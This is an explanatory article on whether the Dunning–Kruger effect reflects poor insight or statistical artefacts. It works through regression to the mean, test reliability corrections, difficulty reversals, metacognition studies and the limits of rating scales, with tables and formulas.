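The slope is real in this group, because its low scorers do overestimate their scores. But nobody in it is irrational or miscalibrated. Telling people that "those who score 50 overestimate by 10 points" wouldn't help, because they could use the advice only if they already knew they had scored 50. Cobeta and Greenberg observe that starting from the average would be irrational for people who knew whether they were skilled or unskilled, but they don't know. If everyone who says 60 said 50 instead, their estimates would be 10 points too low on average.

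The slope depends on how good the signals are:

| SD of the error in the signal | Weight on the signal | Average estimate of people who scored 50 | Slope of the difference plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 54 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 66 | −0.8 |
| No signal at all | 0 | 70 | −1.0 |

All five groups are calibrated, including the last, where everyone says 70 and the average score is 70. For people like these, the slope measures how little information they have about their own performance. That is worth knowing, but it isn't a flaw in their reasoning.

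### By score or by estimate?

Sorting by score and sorting by estimate give different answers because they group people differently. Among people who estimate 60, scores of 50 and 70 are equally common, so the errors of +10 and −10 cancel. Sorting by score puts the overestimators in the group at 50, where nearly everyone else has also overestimated, and the underestimators in the group at 70.

The two slopes divide the same covariance, that of scores and estimates, by different variances. In the example, the covariance is 50, the variance of the scores is 100 and the variance of the estimates is 50. Estimates therefore rise by 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 points for each point of score, while scores rise by 50 ÷ 50 = 1 point for each point of estimate. The difference plot depends on the first slope, and calibration depends on the second.

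Neither ratio determines the other. In the table, the scores (average 70, SD 10) and signals stay the same, but what people report changes. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference.

| What people report | Slope of the difference plot | Average score of those who say 60 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact score | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| The signal itself | 0 | 65 | 10 |
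| Halfway between 70 and the signal | −0.5 | 60 | 7.1 |
| Always 70 | −1 | (nobody says 60) | 10 |
| A random number, spread like the scores | −1 | 70 | 14.1 |

People who report their raw signals have a flat plot, but they are miscalibrated, and their typical error is larger than that of the people who go halfway. Training the calibrated group to remove its slope by trusting first impressions would make its estimates worse. For the random guessers in the bottom row, the pattern reverses when they are sorted by estimate instead of by score. Their low scorers overestimate, but so do the people who give high estimates, while those who estimate 60 underestimate by 10 points on average.

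How to sort the data depends on what someone wants to know. A medical school might want to know how its failing students see themselves, so it would sort by score. Dunning cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on a final exam had expected a B− on average, and those who got an A had expected a B+. The weak students' mistake could matter to their future patients whatever caused it. A student who expects a B− might instead want to know what people who expect a B− usually get, which the averages for each final grade don't show.

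They also don't show that the weak students reasoned badly. Devin Curry suggested in the Daily Nous discussion that American students may be strongly inclined to expect some kind of B. If most students do get a B, those who lean toward expecting one are following the halfway rule.

Sorting by result causes the same problem with yes-or-no judgements. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation as evidence free of regression artefacts. Thirty-six failed, and only three realised it before watching a video of their performance. But 59 students passed, so a student with no idea how they had done would do best to guess "pass". If all 95 had guessed that, none of the 36 would have recognised their failure. The result is good evidence that the failing students didn't know they had failed. To show that they were worse judges than the others, we would also need to know how many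 of those who passed were unsure that they had.

### A real pattern with a disputed cause

Much of the quarrel over whether the effect is "real" comes from confusing the pattern with Kruger and Dunning's explanation of it. Psychologists agree on the pattern, as Joe Rachiele understands it in the Daily Nous discussion. Dunning's defence is that the misjudgements remain whatever produces them. This is a good answer to someone who denies the pattern, but Rachiele says that Dunning thereby concedes the point to someone who denies the explanation.

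McIntosh and Della Sala make the same complaint and accuse Dunning of switching between the two definitions. In *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, Andrew Gelman rejects the choice between "real" and "not real" and would rather ask what is going on. He writes that even if regression explained everything, people with low scores would still be overestimating how well they will do.

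The calibrated group shows that calibrated people can produce a real pattern, but not that actual people are calibrated. Suppose a second group uses the same halfway rule and also expects an average of 70, but the test is harder than its members think and they average only 60. They overestimate by 5 points on average, and those who say 60 average 55. Yet people who score 50 still say 60 on average, and people who score 90 still say 80. The line on the difference plot is therefore the same as before, though more of the group is at its left end. So you can't tell from the line whether people's expectations are sensible or mistaken.

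In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) tried to separate the possible causes by modelling people who combine their beliefs about each answer with their prior beliefs about their ability. Even when the simulated people knew exactly which of their ten answers were right, low scorers overestimated their ability and high scorers slightly underestimated it, because ten answers are limited evidence of ability. Jansen and colleagues call this "a psychological rather than statistical explanation", since the regression happens in people's reasoning and not in the researcher's analysis. When the simulated people had more optimistic prior beliefs, the whole line of estimates was higher, and when they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, it was flatter.

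Jansen and colleagues then ran two studies, one on grammar and one on logical reasoning, with about 4,000 people in each. A model in which low performers are worse at telling whether their answers are right fitted the results better than one in which everyone is equally good at it. This at least partly supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that the fit was slightly better but point out that the extra assumption accounted for only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quartile, the two models' predictions looked the same.

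## How much of the slope comes from test error and general optimism?

In the worked examples so far, the test measured skill perfectly. Real scores also depend on luck, because a student may guess well or happen to have just read the right chapter. Suppose a student who normally gets 60% has a bad day and gets 50%. If she estimates 60%, her point on the difference plot moves left by 10, because her score fell, and up by 10, because her difference rose from 0 to +10. If an equally skilled student also estimates 60% but has a good day and gets 70%, her point moves right by 10 and down by 10. Both students know exactly how good they are, yet a line through their two points has a slope of −1.

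In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) use "luck" to mean anything that affects a result other than skill. They point out that bad luck makes people look both less skilled and more overconfident.

### One test or two

Let each score be skill plus luck, where luck is random, averages zero and is unrelated to skill. The reliability of the test, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is then var(skill) ÷ var(x). Suppose also that estimates rise by b points for each point of skill. (In the earlier formula, b was the slope of estimates against scores. In this section it is their slope against skill.) If people don't know how lucky they were, luck adds nothing to the covariance of scores and estimates, so

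cov(x, y) = b × var(skill) = ρb × var(x).

Estimates therefore rise by only ρb for each point of score, and the difference plot has

slope = ρb − 1.

A perfectly reliable test would give a slope of b − 1, so test error makes the slope more negative by b(1 − ρ). Feld and colleagues derive the same amount in other notation. In their example, luck accounts for half of the variance in scores, and estimates rise point for point with skill. The plot would be flat without the luck, but its slope is −0.5.

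The split-test method uses one set of questions to rank people by skill and a separate set to compute the difference. People who were unlucky on the first set are no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky on the second, so luck no longer pushes a point left and up at the same time. If the two sets are equally reliable, the covariance between the first score and the difference is (b − 1) × var(skill), and

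slope = ρ(b − 1).

With the science literacy test's reliability of 0.84, the formulas give:

| Slope of estimates on skill (b) | No test error | Same questions on both axes | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.84 |

When b is 1, the split-test method correctly gives a flat line, however unreliable the ranking is. When b is 0.6, it gives a slope that is too shallow, because some people who did badly on the first set are better than they looked, and their self-assessment errors on the second set are less extreme. Dividing the slope by the reliability corrects this: −0.336 ÷ 0.84 = −0.40.

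Researchers who have only one test can split it, but shorter tests are less reliable. If the two halves are alike, each has a reliability of ρ ÷ (2 − ρ), which is 0.72 when the full test's reliability, ρ, is 0.84. If b is 0.6, the slope would then be −0.29 instead of −0.34.

### Luck that people know about

Both formulas assume that people don't know how lucky they were. This assumption is reasonable if they predict their results in advance, but many researchers, including Kruger and Dunning, ask after the test. A student leaving an exam may know that the questions suited her, but not that three of her guesses were right. If someone asks how she did on this particular exam, she should raise her estimate to allow for the luck she knows about.

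Suppose everyone knows exactly how much luck changed their score and includes all of it in their estimate. The slope for a single test becomes ρb + (1 − ρ) − 1, which simplifies to ρ(b − 1), the same as for the split-test method. If b is 1, the plot is correctly flat. If b is 0.6 and ρ is 0.84, the slope is −0.34, compared with −0.40 without test error, so using the same questions twice makes the effect look smaller than it is. Most people probably know part of their luck, which would put the slope between −0.50 and −0.34. A single test could therefore make the effect look either larger or smaller than it is.

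Whether the slope needs correcting also depends on whether people are judging their score or their skill. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, a post on the Replication Index blog, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack points out that a student who scored 60% really did get 60% of the questions right. That is true even though the test may be an unreliable measure of ability. Researchers who want to know whether low scorers overestimated their scores should therefore use the uncorrected slope, which includes the effect of luck. They need a correction only to find out whether people with little skill overestimate their skill.

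### Regression plus optimism

According to Feld and colleagues, Krueger and Mueller (2002) were the first to attribute part of the Dunning–Kruger pattern to test error. (Krueger and Kruger are different people.) In *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, Krueger and Mueller argued that regression toward the mean and general optimism together produce the whole pattern, so explaining it doesn't require the unskilled to have a special lack of insight.

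To see why they needed both, suppose that people's estimated percentiles rise by 0.2 for each percentile of actual rank. The bottom quartile averages 12.5 and the top quartile 87.5, so the gaps depend on the average estimate:

| Average estimate, everyone | Bottom quartile's estimate | Gap | Top quartile's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.5 | +30 | 57.5 | −30 |
| 65 | 57.5 | +45 | 72.5 | −15 |
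| 35 | 27.5 | +15 | 42.5 | −45 |

The gap falls by 60 points from the bottom quartile to the top in every row, so the slope is always −0.8 and none of it comes from general optimism. Optimism raises the whole line, which makes the bottom group look very overconfident and the top group look nearly accurate. Kruger and Dunning's logic study resembles the middle row, with gaps of about +50 and −18.

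In a replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors were no longer lopsided once they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. This is because removing the optimism turns the middle row of the table into the top row, where the gaps are equal and opposite, while removing the regression would leave everyone 15 points too high. Krueger and Mueller also looked for other variables that might explain how low skill leads to poor self-assessment, but found no evidence for any of them.

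To deal with test error, Krueger and Mueller used one test to measure skill and another to compute the difference between self-assessment and performance. Feld and colleagues object that these tests were too unreliable. The correlation between the two tests was 0.56 for the easy version and only 0.17 for the difficult one. By the split-test formula, a true slope of −0.6 would appear as about −0.34 on the easy tests and −0.10 on the difficult ones. Krueger and Mueller's null result is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

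Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal. In a passage that Schimmack quotes, they agreed that unreliable tests can contribute to the errors of top and bottom performers but wrote that unreliability "cannot fully explain this miscalibration".

### How much a correction removes

Six years later, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, tried to measure how much of the pattern test error explains (*Why the unskilled are unaware*, 2008). They asked 124 students in a psychology course to judge their results at the end of a 40-point exam, and again at the end of a second exam five weeks later. The correlation between the two exams was 0.52 for percentile ranks and 0.50 for points, and they used these values as the exam's reliability.

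The bottom quartile estimated that its exam result was at the 61st percentile, when it was at the 15th. The top quartile estimated the 73rd percentile, when it was at the 87th. In points, the bottom quartile estimated 30.4 and scored 22.2, while the top quartile estimated 32.9 and scored 34.8.

Ehrlinger and colleagues fitted a line to estimates against scores, divided its slope by the test's reliability, and redrew the line through the same averages. On a test with reliability ρ, the slope is ρb, so dividing by ρ recovers b, the slope without test error. On the fitted lines, the correction reduced the bottom group's overestimate from 49 percentile points to about 44, and from 8.4 exam points to 7.2. It reduced the top group's underestimate from 1.7 exam points to 0.2. They concluded that test error explained very little of the bottom group's overestimation.

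The quartile averages allow a rough comparison of all three methods on the same students. Estimated percentiles rose by 12 points while actual percentiles rose by 72, so ρb is about 0.17 and b is about 0.32.

| Method | Formula | Slope of the difference plot |
|---|---|---|
| Same exam on both axes | ρb − 1 | −0.83 |
| One exam for ranking, the other for the difference | ρ(b − 1) | −0.35 |
| Correction to perfect reliability | b − 1 | −0.68 |

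Using two exams could make more than half of the slope disappear, while correcting for reliability could leave four-fifths of it. This difference in method probably explains much of why Krueger and Mueller reached such different conclusions from their opponents. The reliability correction is the better guide to the size of the slope because the two-exam figure has its own error in the opposite direction.

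The correction was small even though the exam was not very reliable, because test error steepens the slope by b(1 − ρ) and b was only about 0.32. If estimates had been unrelated to skill, the slope would have been −1 at any reliability, and the correction would have been zero. A small correction can therefore mean that estimates barely follow skill, rather than that the test measures skill well.

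The corrected line also describes someone whose true standing is at the 15th percentile, but most students in the bottom quartile were stronger than that. With a correlation of 0.52 between the exams, students who averaged the 15th percentile on the first would average about the 31st on the second. They placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, which was 46 points above their result on the exam they had just taken but only about 30 points above how they would usually do.

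The correlation between two exams is also only a rough measure of luck. The second exam came five weeks after the first, and some students must have studied harder for one than for the other. A student who skipped the reading for the first exam knows she skipped it, but the correction counts the effect on her score as bad luck she couldn't have foreseen.

In their second study, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 58 people at a college debate tournament to guess the scores that judges had given them. Nearly all the scores fell between 22 and 27, with a reliability of 0.85. The bottom quartile overestimated its score by 2.0 points before the correction and 1.9 after it.

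Feld and colleagues criticise this method, but their description of it differs from the one Ehrlinger and colleagues give. Feld's team says that the slope of the *differences* was divided by the reliability, which would make things worse. For the psychology exam, it would turn −0.83 into −1.6, which would mean that better students gave lower estimates. Ehrlinger and colleagues write that they fitted the line to the estimates themselves, and their results fit that description, since the overestimates got smaller.

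Feld and colleagues made their own correction with an instrumental variable, which here is a second measure of skill whose luck is unrelated to luck on the exam. They divided the covariance between the difference and the second measure by the covariance between the two measures:

cov(y − x, second measure) ÷ cov(x, second measure) = (b − 1) × var(skill) ÷ var(skill) = b − 1.

Luck drops out of both covariances, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate of reliability. Economics students at Maastricht University predicted their grades four weeks before an exam, with gift vouchers offered for accurate predictions. The 67 students in the analysis predicted an average grade of 7.07 out of 10 and got an average of 6.45. The second measure was their average grade across about eight first-year courses.

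The ordinary slope was −0.77, and the corrected slope was −0.60. Test error therefore accounted for 0.17 of the slope, or 22%. The rough figures for the psychology exam give 18%. Feld and colleagues think that −0.60 may be too shallow, because students who were lucky in their first year may have become more confident as a result.

Dunning cites this study in reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, who call using one score for both purposes "double-dipping". He writes that his group now uses the study's technique whenever it can.

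### What a perfect test would leave

Schimmack thinks this line of research answers the wrong objection. He argues that of Krueger and Mueller's two objections, test error mattered less than the shared-variable effect, which does not depend on test error. A correction for reliability can't remove that effect, because the correction is designed to recover b − 1, the slope that a perfect test would give.

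Schimmack quotes Dunning writing in 2011 and 2015 that corrections for test error had dealt with the regression argument. Schimmack is right that they hadn't. The corrected slopes of −0.68 and −0.60 show that test error is a minor cause, but we would expect slopes like these if people of all skill levels were equally bad at estimating their scores.

Schimmack goes further and calls the effect a "statistical necessity", which is too strong, since b could have been 1. Dunning also wrote in 2011 that calling the pattern a regression effect merely relabels it, because the weak relation between perception and reality still has to be explained. Schimmack replies that no explanation is needed beyond people's uncertainty about how they did. But that is a psychological explanation too, and it differs from Kruger and Dunning's because it applies to everyone, skilled or not.

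### When the best performers are the most wrong

This rival explanation, the noise-plus-bias account, holds that people are generally poor at estimating their performance, so they fall back toward some common default, such as "a bit above average". That default is close to the truth for skilled people but far too high for unskilled people. "Noise" here has to mean uncertainty that makes people rely on the default, since random scatter alone leaves the plot flat.

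If the account is right, changing the default should change which group is most wrong. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006 with easy and difficult versions of trivia questions and a word game. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, Burson and her colleagues made the quiz questions in one study harder by requiring very precise answers.

People's estimates of their rank depended heavily on which version they were given and only weakly on how well they had done. After easy tasks, nearly everyone thought they had done well compared with others, so the top performers were about right and the bottom performers' estimates were far too high. After difficult tasks, nearly everyone thought they had done badly, so the bottom performers were fairly accurate and the top performers greatly underestimated themselves. These results correspond to the middle and bottom rows of the percentile table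 above, with the slope still negative but the line lower.

McIntosh and Della Sala say that the dual-burden account cannot explain this reversal. The reversal shows that we can't infer a lack of insight from the size of a group's error, since by that reasoning the best performers on a hard quiz would lack insight. But it doesn't show that insight is equal at all skill levels. Weak performers with worse insight could still look accurate by luck if the default self-estimate was low.

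Ehrlinger and colleagues argued that Burson's team had chosen unfamiliar tasks at the extremes of difficulty, whereas students know a good deal about exams and how their classmates do on them. They also argued that the tests in the 1999 paper were not easy. Participants averaged 49% correct on the card puzzles and 66% on the grammar test, and the bottom quartile overestimated its rank on both.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because Burson's argument is about how difficult a task *seems*. The students in the bottom quartile on the card puzzles got almost nothing right but thought they had solved more than half, so the puzzles can't have seemed very hard to them. This doesn't explain why the puzzles seemed manageable. If the students were applying a wrong rule without noticing, as Kruger and Dunning would say, then the default itself partly depends on skill.

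Moore and Healy found that difficulty pushes people's estimates of their own scores in the opposite direction from their estimates of rank. Burson's team mostly studied ranks, so Ehrlinger and colleagues also asked participants to estimate their scores. The bottom quartile overestimated those too.

General optimism doesn't seem to come from people hiding a more accurate opinion to save face. When Ehrlinger and colleagues offered incentives for accuracy in three further studies, the bottom quartile still overestimated its percentile by 45 to 53 points.

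### Separate puzzles for skill and error

McIntosh and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the noise-plus-bias account, combining the split-test method with confidence ratings. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data.

Each puzzle was a 3 × 3 grid of shapes with one missing, and participants chose between two possible answers. The puzzle disappeared after 17 seconds. The 151 participants first did 48 baseline puzzles, which measured their skill, and then 90 test puzzles. After each test puzzle, they rated their confidence from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they estimated their rank among 100 Edinburgh University students and their score on a scale where 0 meant pure guessing and 100 meant perfect.

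The correlation between baseline and test scores was 0.75, so the baseline was a good measure of skill. (All correlations use ranks unless stated otherwise.) The correlation between baseline skill and error was −0.57 for estimates of rank (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.47) and −0.43 for estimates of score (−0.55 to −0.28). The pattern therefore persisted even though no puzzle counted toward both skill and error.

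Using separate puzzles removes the part of the slope that comes from luck on both axes. If estimates had risen point for point with skill, the correlations would have been close to zero. The remaining slope comes from b being below 1, and luck in the baseline scores weakens it somewhat. McIntosh and colleagues trace this slope to the weak relation between estimates and performance, which had ordinary correlations of only 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score.

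The two kinds of estimate also had opposite biases. Participants overestimated their rank, at 58.3 on average, and the bottom of the group was further off than the top. They underestimated their score, at 62.4 on average when the actual average was 77.5, and here the top was further off. Burson's reversal therefore appears within one group of people doing one set of puzzles. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that participants didn't allow enough for practice, since the average score on the baseline puzzles had been only 55.8.

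### Do poor performers have worse insight?

The confidence ratings gave McIntosh and colleagues a way to measure insight without asking for an overall estimate. They used three measures:

- **Metacognitive sensitivity** is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Its scale is the same as that of d′, a standard measure of how well people tell the right option from the wrong one.
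- **Metacognitive efficiency** is sensitivity divided by d′. If someone's d′ is 2 but their confidence ratings reflect a sensitivity of only 1.5, their efficiency is 0.75, so their ratings don't use all the information behind their answers.
- **Metacognitive bias** is overall confidence. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for right and wrong answers separately and then took the midpoint, so that people who got more answers right would not look more confident for that reason alone.

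Sensitivity rose with performance on the test puzzles (correlation 0.66), so poor performers were worse at telling which of their answers were right. Efficiency did not rise with performance (correlation −0.13, with an interval that included zero), so poor performers used the information they had about as well as anyone else. But they had less of it, since someone who can't see the pattern in a puzzle has little to go on when choosing an answer or judging it.

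These results support a weak version of the dual-burden account, in which a lack of skill leaves people with less information about their mistakes. They count against a stronger version, in which unskilled people are also worse at using that information. Jansen and colleagues found that low performers are worse at judging their answers, which is compatible with the weak version because a lack of information would be enough to produce that result.

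Metacognitive bias correlated with performance at +0.30, so poor performers were less confident than good ones, but it is less clear whether their confidence was low enough. The poorest performers were barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the best performers gave similar ratings to the puzzles they got wrong. This comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because a strong performer may have had good reasons for choosing a wrong answer, whereas the weakest performers were close to guessing on all 90 puzzles.

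### Which differences drive the error?

Poor performers did have less insight in one sense, so McIntosh and colleagues tested whether that caused their overestimates. They used a path analysis, which divides the relation between two variables into routes through other variables. The routes from baseline skill to error ran through test performance and the three confidence measures. A route with a negative value contributes to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, and one with a positive value counteracts it.

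| Route from skill to error | Rank, full model | Score, full model | Score, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | −0.69 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Confidence measures together | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Total | −0.54 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

For estimates of rank, the whole pattern came through performance, and the confidence measures slightly weakened it. The full model for estimates of score was less clear, because the confidence measures had an effect in the direction Kruger and Dunning would predict, but neither route was distinguishable from zero. The researchers then dropped routes that might be zero, as planned. In the reduced model, performance again produced the pattern, and metacognitive sensitivity, the only confidence measure left, weakened it.

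McIntosh and colleagues then tried an unplanned model with performance alone and judged it overwhelmingly better by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower values are better. But AIC values are comparable only between models of the same data, and removing a measure from a path model also removes that measure's data from the calculation. The AIC fell by roughly 1,300 to 1,400 for each confidence measure they dropped, whichever measure it was, so the huge improvement probably reflects the smaller number of variables. Their case doesn't depend on this comparison, because the planned models already gave the confidence measures no role in producing the pattern.

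The path analysis has a more serious limit. Error is calculated by subtracting performance from the estimate, so we would expect a strong negative route through performance if estimates hardly follow performance, whatever the reason. The analysis also assumes that insight moves everyone's error in the same direction, but better insight should lower the estimates of people who overestimate themselves and raise the estimates of people who underestimate themselves. Since most participants probably underestimated their scores (the average estimate was 15 points too low), a positive route through sensitivity could mean that insight was making estimates *more* accurate. The results are good evidence that a lack of insight does not simply inflate estimates, but weaker evidence that it has nothing to do with why estimates change so little with performance.

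An earlier experiment that McIntosh and Della Sala describe avoids part of this problem by changing performance directly. The researchers had people point at dots flashed on a touchscreen and rate each attempt. People with poor aim overestimated their accuracy more and had less insight into which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then gave people with poor aim bigger dots and people with good aim smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half of them. People with poor aim still had less insight, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. Poor insight was evidently not enough to produce the pattern without a difference in performance. Kruger and Dunning might answer that pointing at dots is not the kind of task they had in mind, because knowing whether you hit a dot doesn't require the skill of hitting it.

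## What do the limits of the scale do to the plot?

Nobody can estimate their score at more than 100% or less than 0%. A student who scored 20 can therefore overestimate by as much as 80 points but underestimate by only 20, and for a student who scored 80 it is the other way round. In general, the difference has to satisfy

−x ≤ y − x ≤ 100 − x.

| Score | Lowest possible difference | Highest possible difference |
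|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +100 |
| 20 | −20 | +80 |
| 50 | −50 | +50 |
| 80 | −80 | +20 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 |

On a difference plot, the limits of the scale are two parallel lines with a slope of −1, and every point lies in the band between them. The band does not force the data to slope, because accurate estimates fit inside it at every score. They lie on the horizontal line at zero, which runs from the band's bottom left corner to its top right corner.

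The limits of the scale rule out some patterns. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the average estimates follow a straight line, the plot can't slope upward, because someone who scored 0 can't underestimate their score and someone who scored 100 can't overestimate it. A flat line at +20 is also impossible beyond a score of 80. If everyone tried to add 20 points to their score, people who scored 90 could add only 10, and people who scored 100 could add nothing. General optimism would therefore bend the line down at the right-hand end, whereas on a scale without limits it would only raise the line.

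Coarser scales leave even less room to err in both directions. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) credit Krajc and Ortmann (2008) with noticing that students in the bottom quartile who misjudge their quartile can only place themselves too high, while those in the top can only place themselves too low.

### Uncertainty near a limit

The shared-variable effect occurs even on a scale with no limits. Limits can produce a slope in a different way, by cutting off some of people's errors. Suppose everyone's impression of their score is 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. People who scored 50 say 40 or 60, which averages 50. People who scored 95 say 85 or 100, because the scale doesn't go up to 105. Their average estimate is 92.5, which is 2.5 points too low, although their impressions were unbiased. People who scored 5 overestimate by the same amount on average.

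These are ceiling and floor effects, which Haqiqatkhah (2025), in *Floor and ceiling effects*, describes as the clustering of scores around the ends of a scale. Their size depends on how far a score is from the limit compared with the usual size of the errors. For errors that follow a bell curve:

| Distance from the limit, in SDs of the error | Estimates cut off | Change in the average, in SDs | Change if the SD is 12.7 points |
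|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

The effect has almost disappeared two standard deviations from the limit.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, measured the effect of the scale's limits separately from the shared-variable effect. In the studies they reviewed, people choose between two answers to a general knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Researchers subtract the percentage of correct answers from the average confidence and plot the result against the percentage correct. Each point represents a set of questions rather than a person. The plot slopes downward, with overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on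 easy ones.

Juslin and colleagues found a slope of −0.63 in 17 data sets from their own laboratory. They estimated that people's use of the confidence scale had a random error with an SD of about 14 percentage points, and calculated that the limits alone would then produce a slope of −0.22. Subtracting this left −0.41. Correcting instead for chance errors in the percentage correct, which enter both axes, left −0.42. Both corrections together left −0.20, with a 95% interval that included zero. Each effect accounted for about a third of the original slope, though these shares are rough with so few data sets. The limits had this much effect because the scale is only 50 points wide, so no score is more than 25 points from an end.

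### What unequal room can't explain

Nuhfer and colleagues attribute much of the usual pattern to the limits of the scale. They report that people in every quartile of their science literacy data overestimated and underestimated about equally often, but low scorers had room for larger overestimates and high scorers had room for larger underestimates.

The limits of the scale matter only if people's errors are large enough to reach them. The differences in those data had a standard deviation of 18.4 points. If the errors had the same standard deviation, someone who scored 90 was only about half a standard deviation from the ceiling, which would lower the average estimate at that score by 3.4 points. This could easily explain why the professors in the study underestimated themselves by 2.4 points. But someone who scored 50 was 2.7 standard deviations from the floor, so the floor can't explain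 why people with scores near 50 overestimated themselves.

Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, repeat the argument with 11,229 test scores and call the effect "an illusion produced by probability". They also find that disengaged participants who guessed at random could account for nearly all of the gross overestimates. People who choose their self-ratings at random use the whole scale, so the unequal room for error above and below their scores affects them fully. But their overestimates come from not taking the study seriously, so researchers would remove these participants rather than correct for the scale's limits.

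Cutting errors off at the limits of the scale moves the average estimate toward the middle but never past it, provided errors are as likely to be too high as too low by any given amount. Even with enormous errors, half of the low scorers would say 0 and half would say 100, for an average of 50. In Kruger and Dunning's humour study, the bottom quartile was at the 12th percentile and placed itself at the 58th, so limits alone can't have produced that result.

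General optimism combined with the scale's upper limit doesn't always explain the pattern. On the seven-question reasoning test in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, the bottom quartile overestimated its score by more than four questions. If the top quartile, whose actual scores averaged 4.25, had been equally optimistic, its estimates would have averaged more than 8 without the limit and piled up at 7 with it. Its estimates actually averaged 5.25 with an SD of 1.05, so most were well below the limit.

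### The Moscow statistics exam

Magnus and Peresetsky make the strongest claim for the scale's limits, that they explain the Dunning–Kruger effect without any psychology. Their data come from 665 second-year students at the International College of Economics and Finance in Moscow, who took a statistics exam between 2016 and 2019. The exam had two 80-minute parts, each worth 50 points. After the first part, and before seeing the second, 97% of students predicted their total grade out of 100. Students whose predictions were within 3 points of their actual grade got one extra point.

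Magnus and Peresetsky used only the second of the course's three yearly exams. In the first, students might not yet have understood the benefit of a careful prediction. In the third, a grade below 25 meant failing the course, and many students therefore chose predictions that would raise a 24 to a 25.

The two economists then shifted each year's predictions so that their average equaled that year's average grade. In 2017, the average grade was 33.3 and the average prediction was 38.5, so they lowered every prediction from that year by 5.2 points. They raised the predictions from the other three years by between 2.8 and 3.7 points. The adjusted data therefore contain no general optimism or pessimism in any year.

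The adjustment is a reasonable way to combine exams of different difficulty, but it removes some evidence about self-assessment. Average grades varied from 33.3 to 43.0 over the four years, while average predictions stayed between 37.5 and 39.3. A line through the four yearly averages on a difference plot has a slope of about −0.97. As a group, the students hardly changed their predictions when grades were low, even though they had already seen half of the exam.

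### From fixed limits to random ones

The model starts from the prediction that a student would make if the scale had no limits, called y\*:

y\* = x + error.

The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and the same SD, σ, at every grade. Students report y\* if it is between 0 and 100, 0 if it is lower, and 100 if it is higher. Economists call this a tobit model, after James Tobin, and describe the values beyond the limits as censored.

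Magnus and Peresetsky derive the average prediction at each grade:

average prediction = x × P(inside) + σ × [φ(x ÷ σ) − φ((100 − x) ÷ σ)] + 100 × P(above).

P(inside) is the probability that y\* falls between the limits, P(above) is the probability that it falls above 100, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If σ is zero, the average prediction equals the grade. As σ grows, the curve of average prediction against grade flattens, with low grades overestimated and high grades underestimated.

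They estimated σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed predictions most probable, and got 12.5 points. Because no student predicts exactly 0 or 100, they made the limits random in a second version. A student whose y\* is above 100 reports 100 minus a random amount, and a student whose y\* is below 0 reports a random amount above 0. Each limit has its own SD for these amounts.

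Maximum likelihood gave an error SD of 12.7 in this version. The resulting curve was close to the data at low grades but less so at high ones, which Magnus and Peresetsky attribute to the small number of students with high grades. They then refitted the model by drawing a smooth curve of the average prediction near each grade and choosing the SDs that brought the model's curve closest to it. This gave a near-perfect fit, but the error SD rose to 29.6.

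The average differences below follow from their formulas and estimates:

| Version | Error SD | SD at lower limit | SD at upper limit | Grade 20 | Grade 40 | Grade 60 | Grade 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits, maximum likelihood | 12.5 | – | – | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Random limits, maximum likelihood | 12.7 | 22.8 | 31.3 | +1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Random limits, fitted to the smooth curve | 29.6 | 0 | 33.1 | +4.3 | +0.4 | −3.3 | −10.9 |

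### Can 12.7 points reach a limit?

The average grade was about 40. With an error SD of 12.7, a student with that grade is 40 ÷ 12.7 = 3.15 standard deviations from the lower limit and has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of reaching it. The upper limit is 4.7 standard deviations away, and fewer than 2 in a million such students would reach it. If all 665 students had a grade of 40, we would expect fewer than one to reach either limit. At a grade of 20, about 6% would reach the lower one.

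When the error SD matches the students' real errors, the limits of the scale have almost no effect on the typical student. In the first two rows of the table, the difference plot is almost flat between grades of 40 and 60. The third row closely follows the smooth curve, which is already more than 3 points below zero at a grade of 60.

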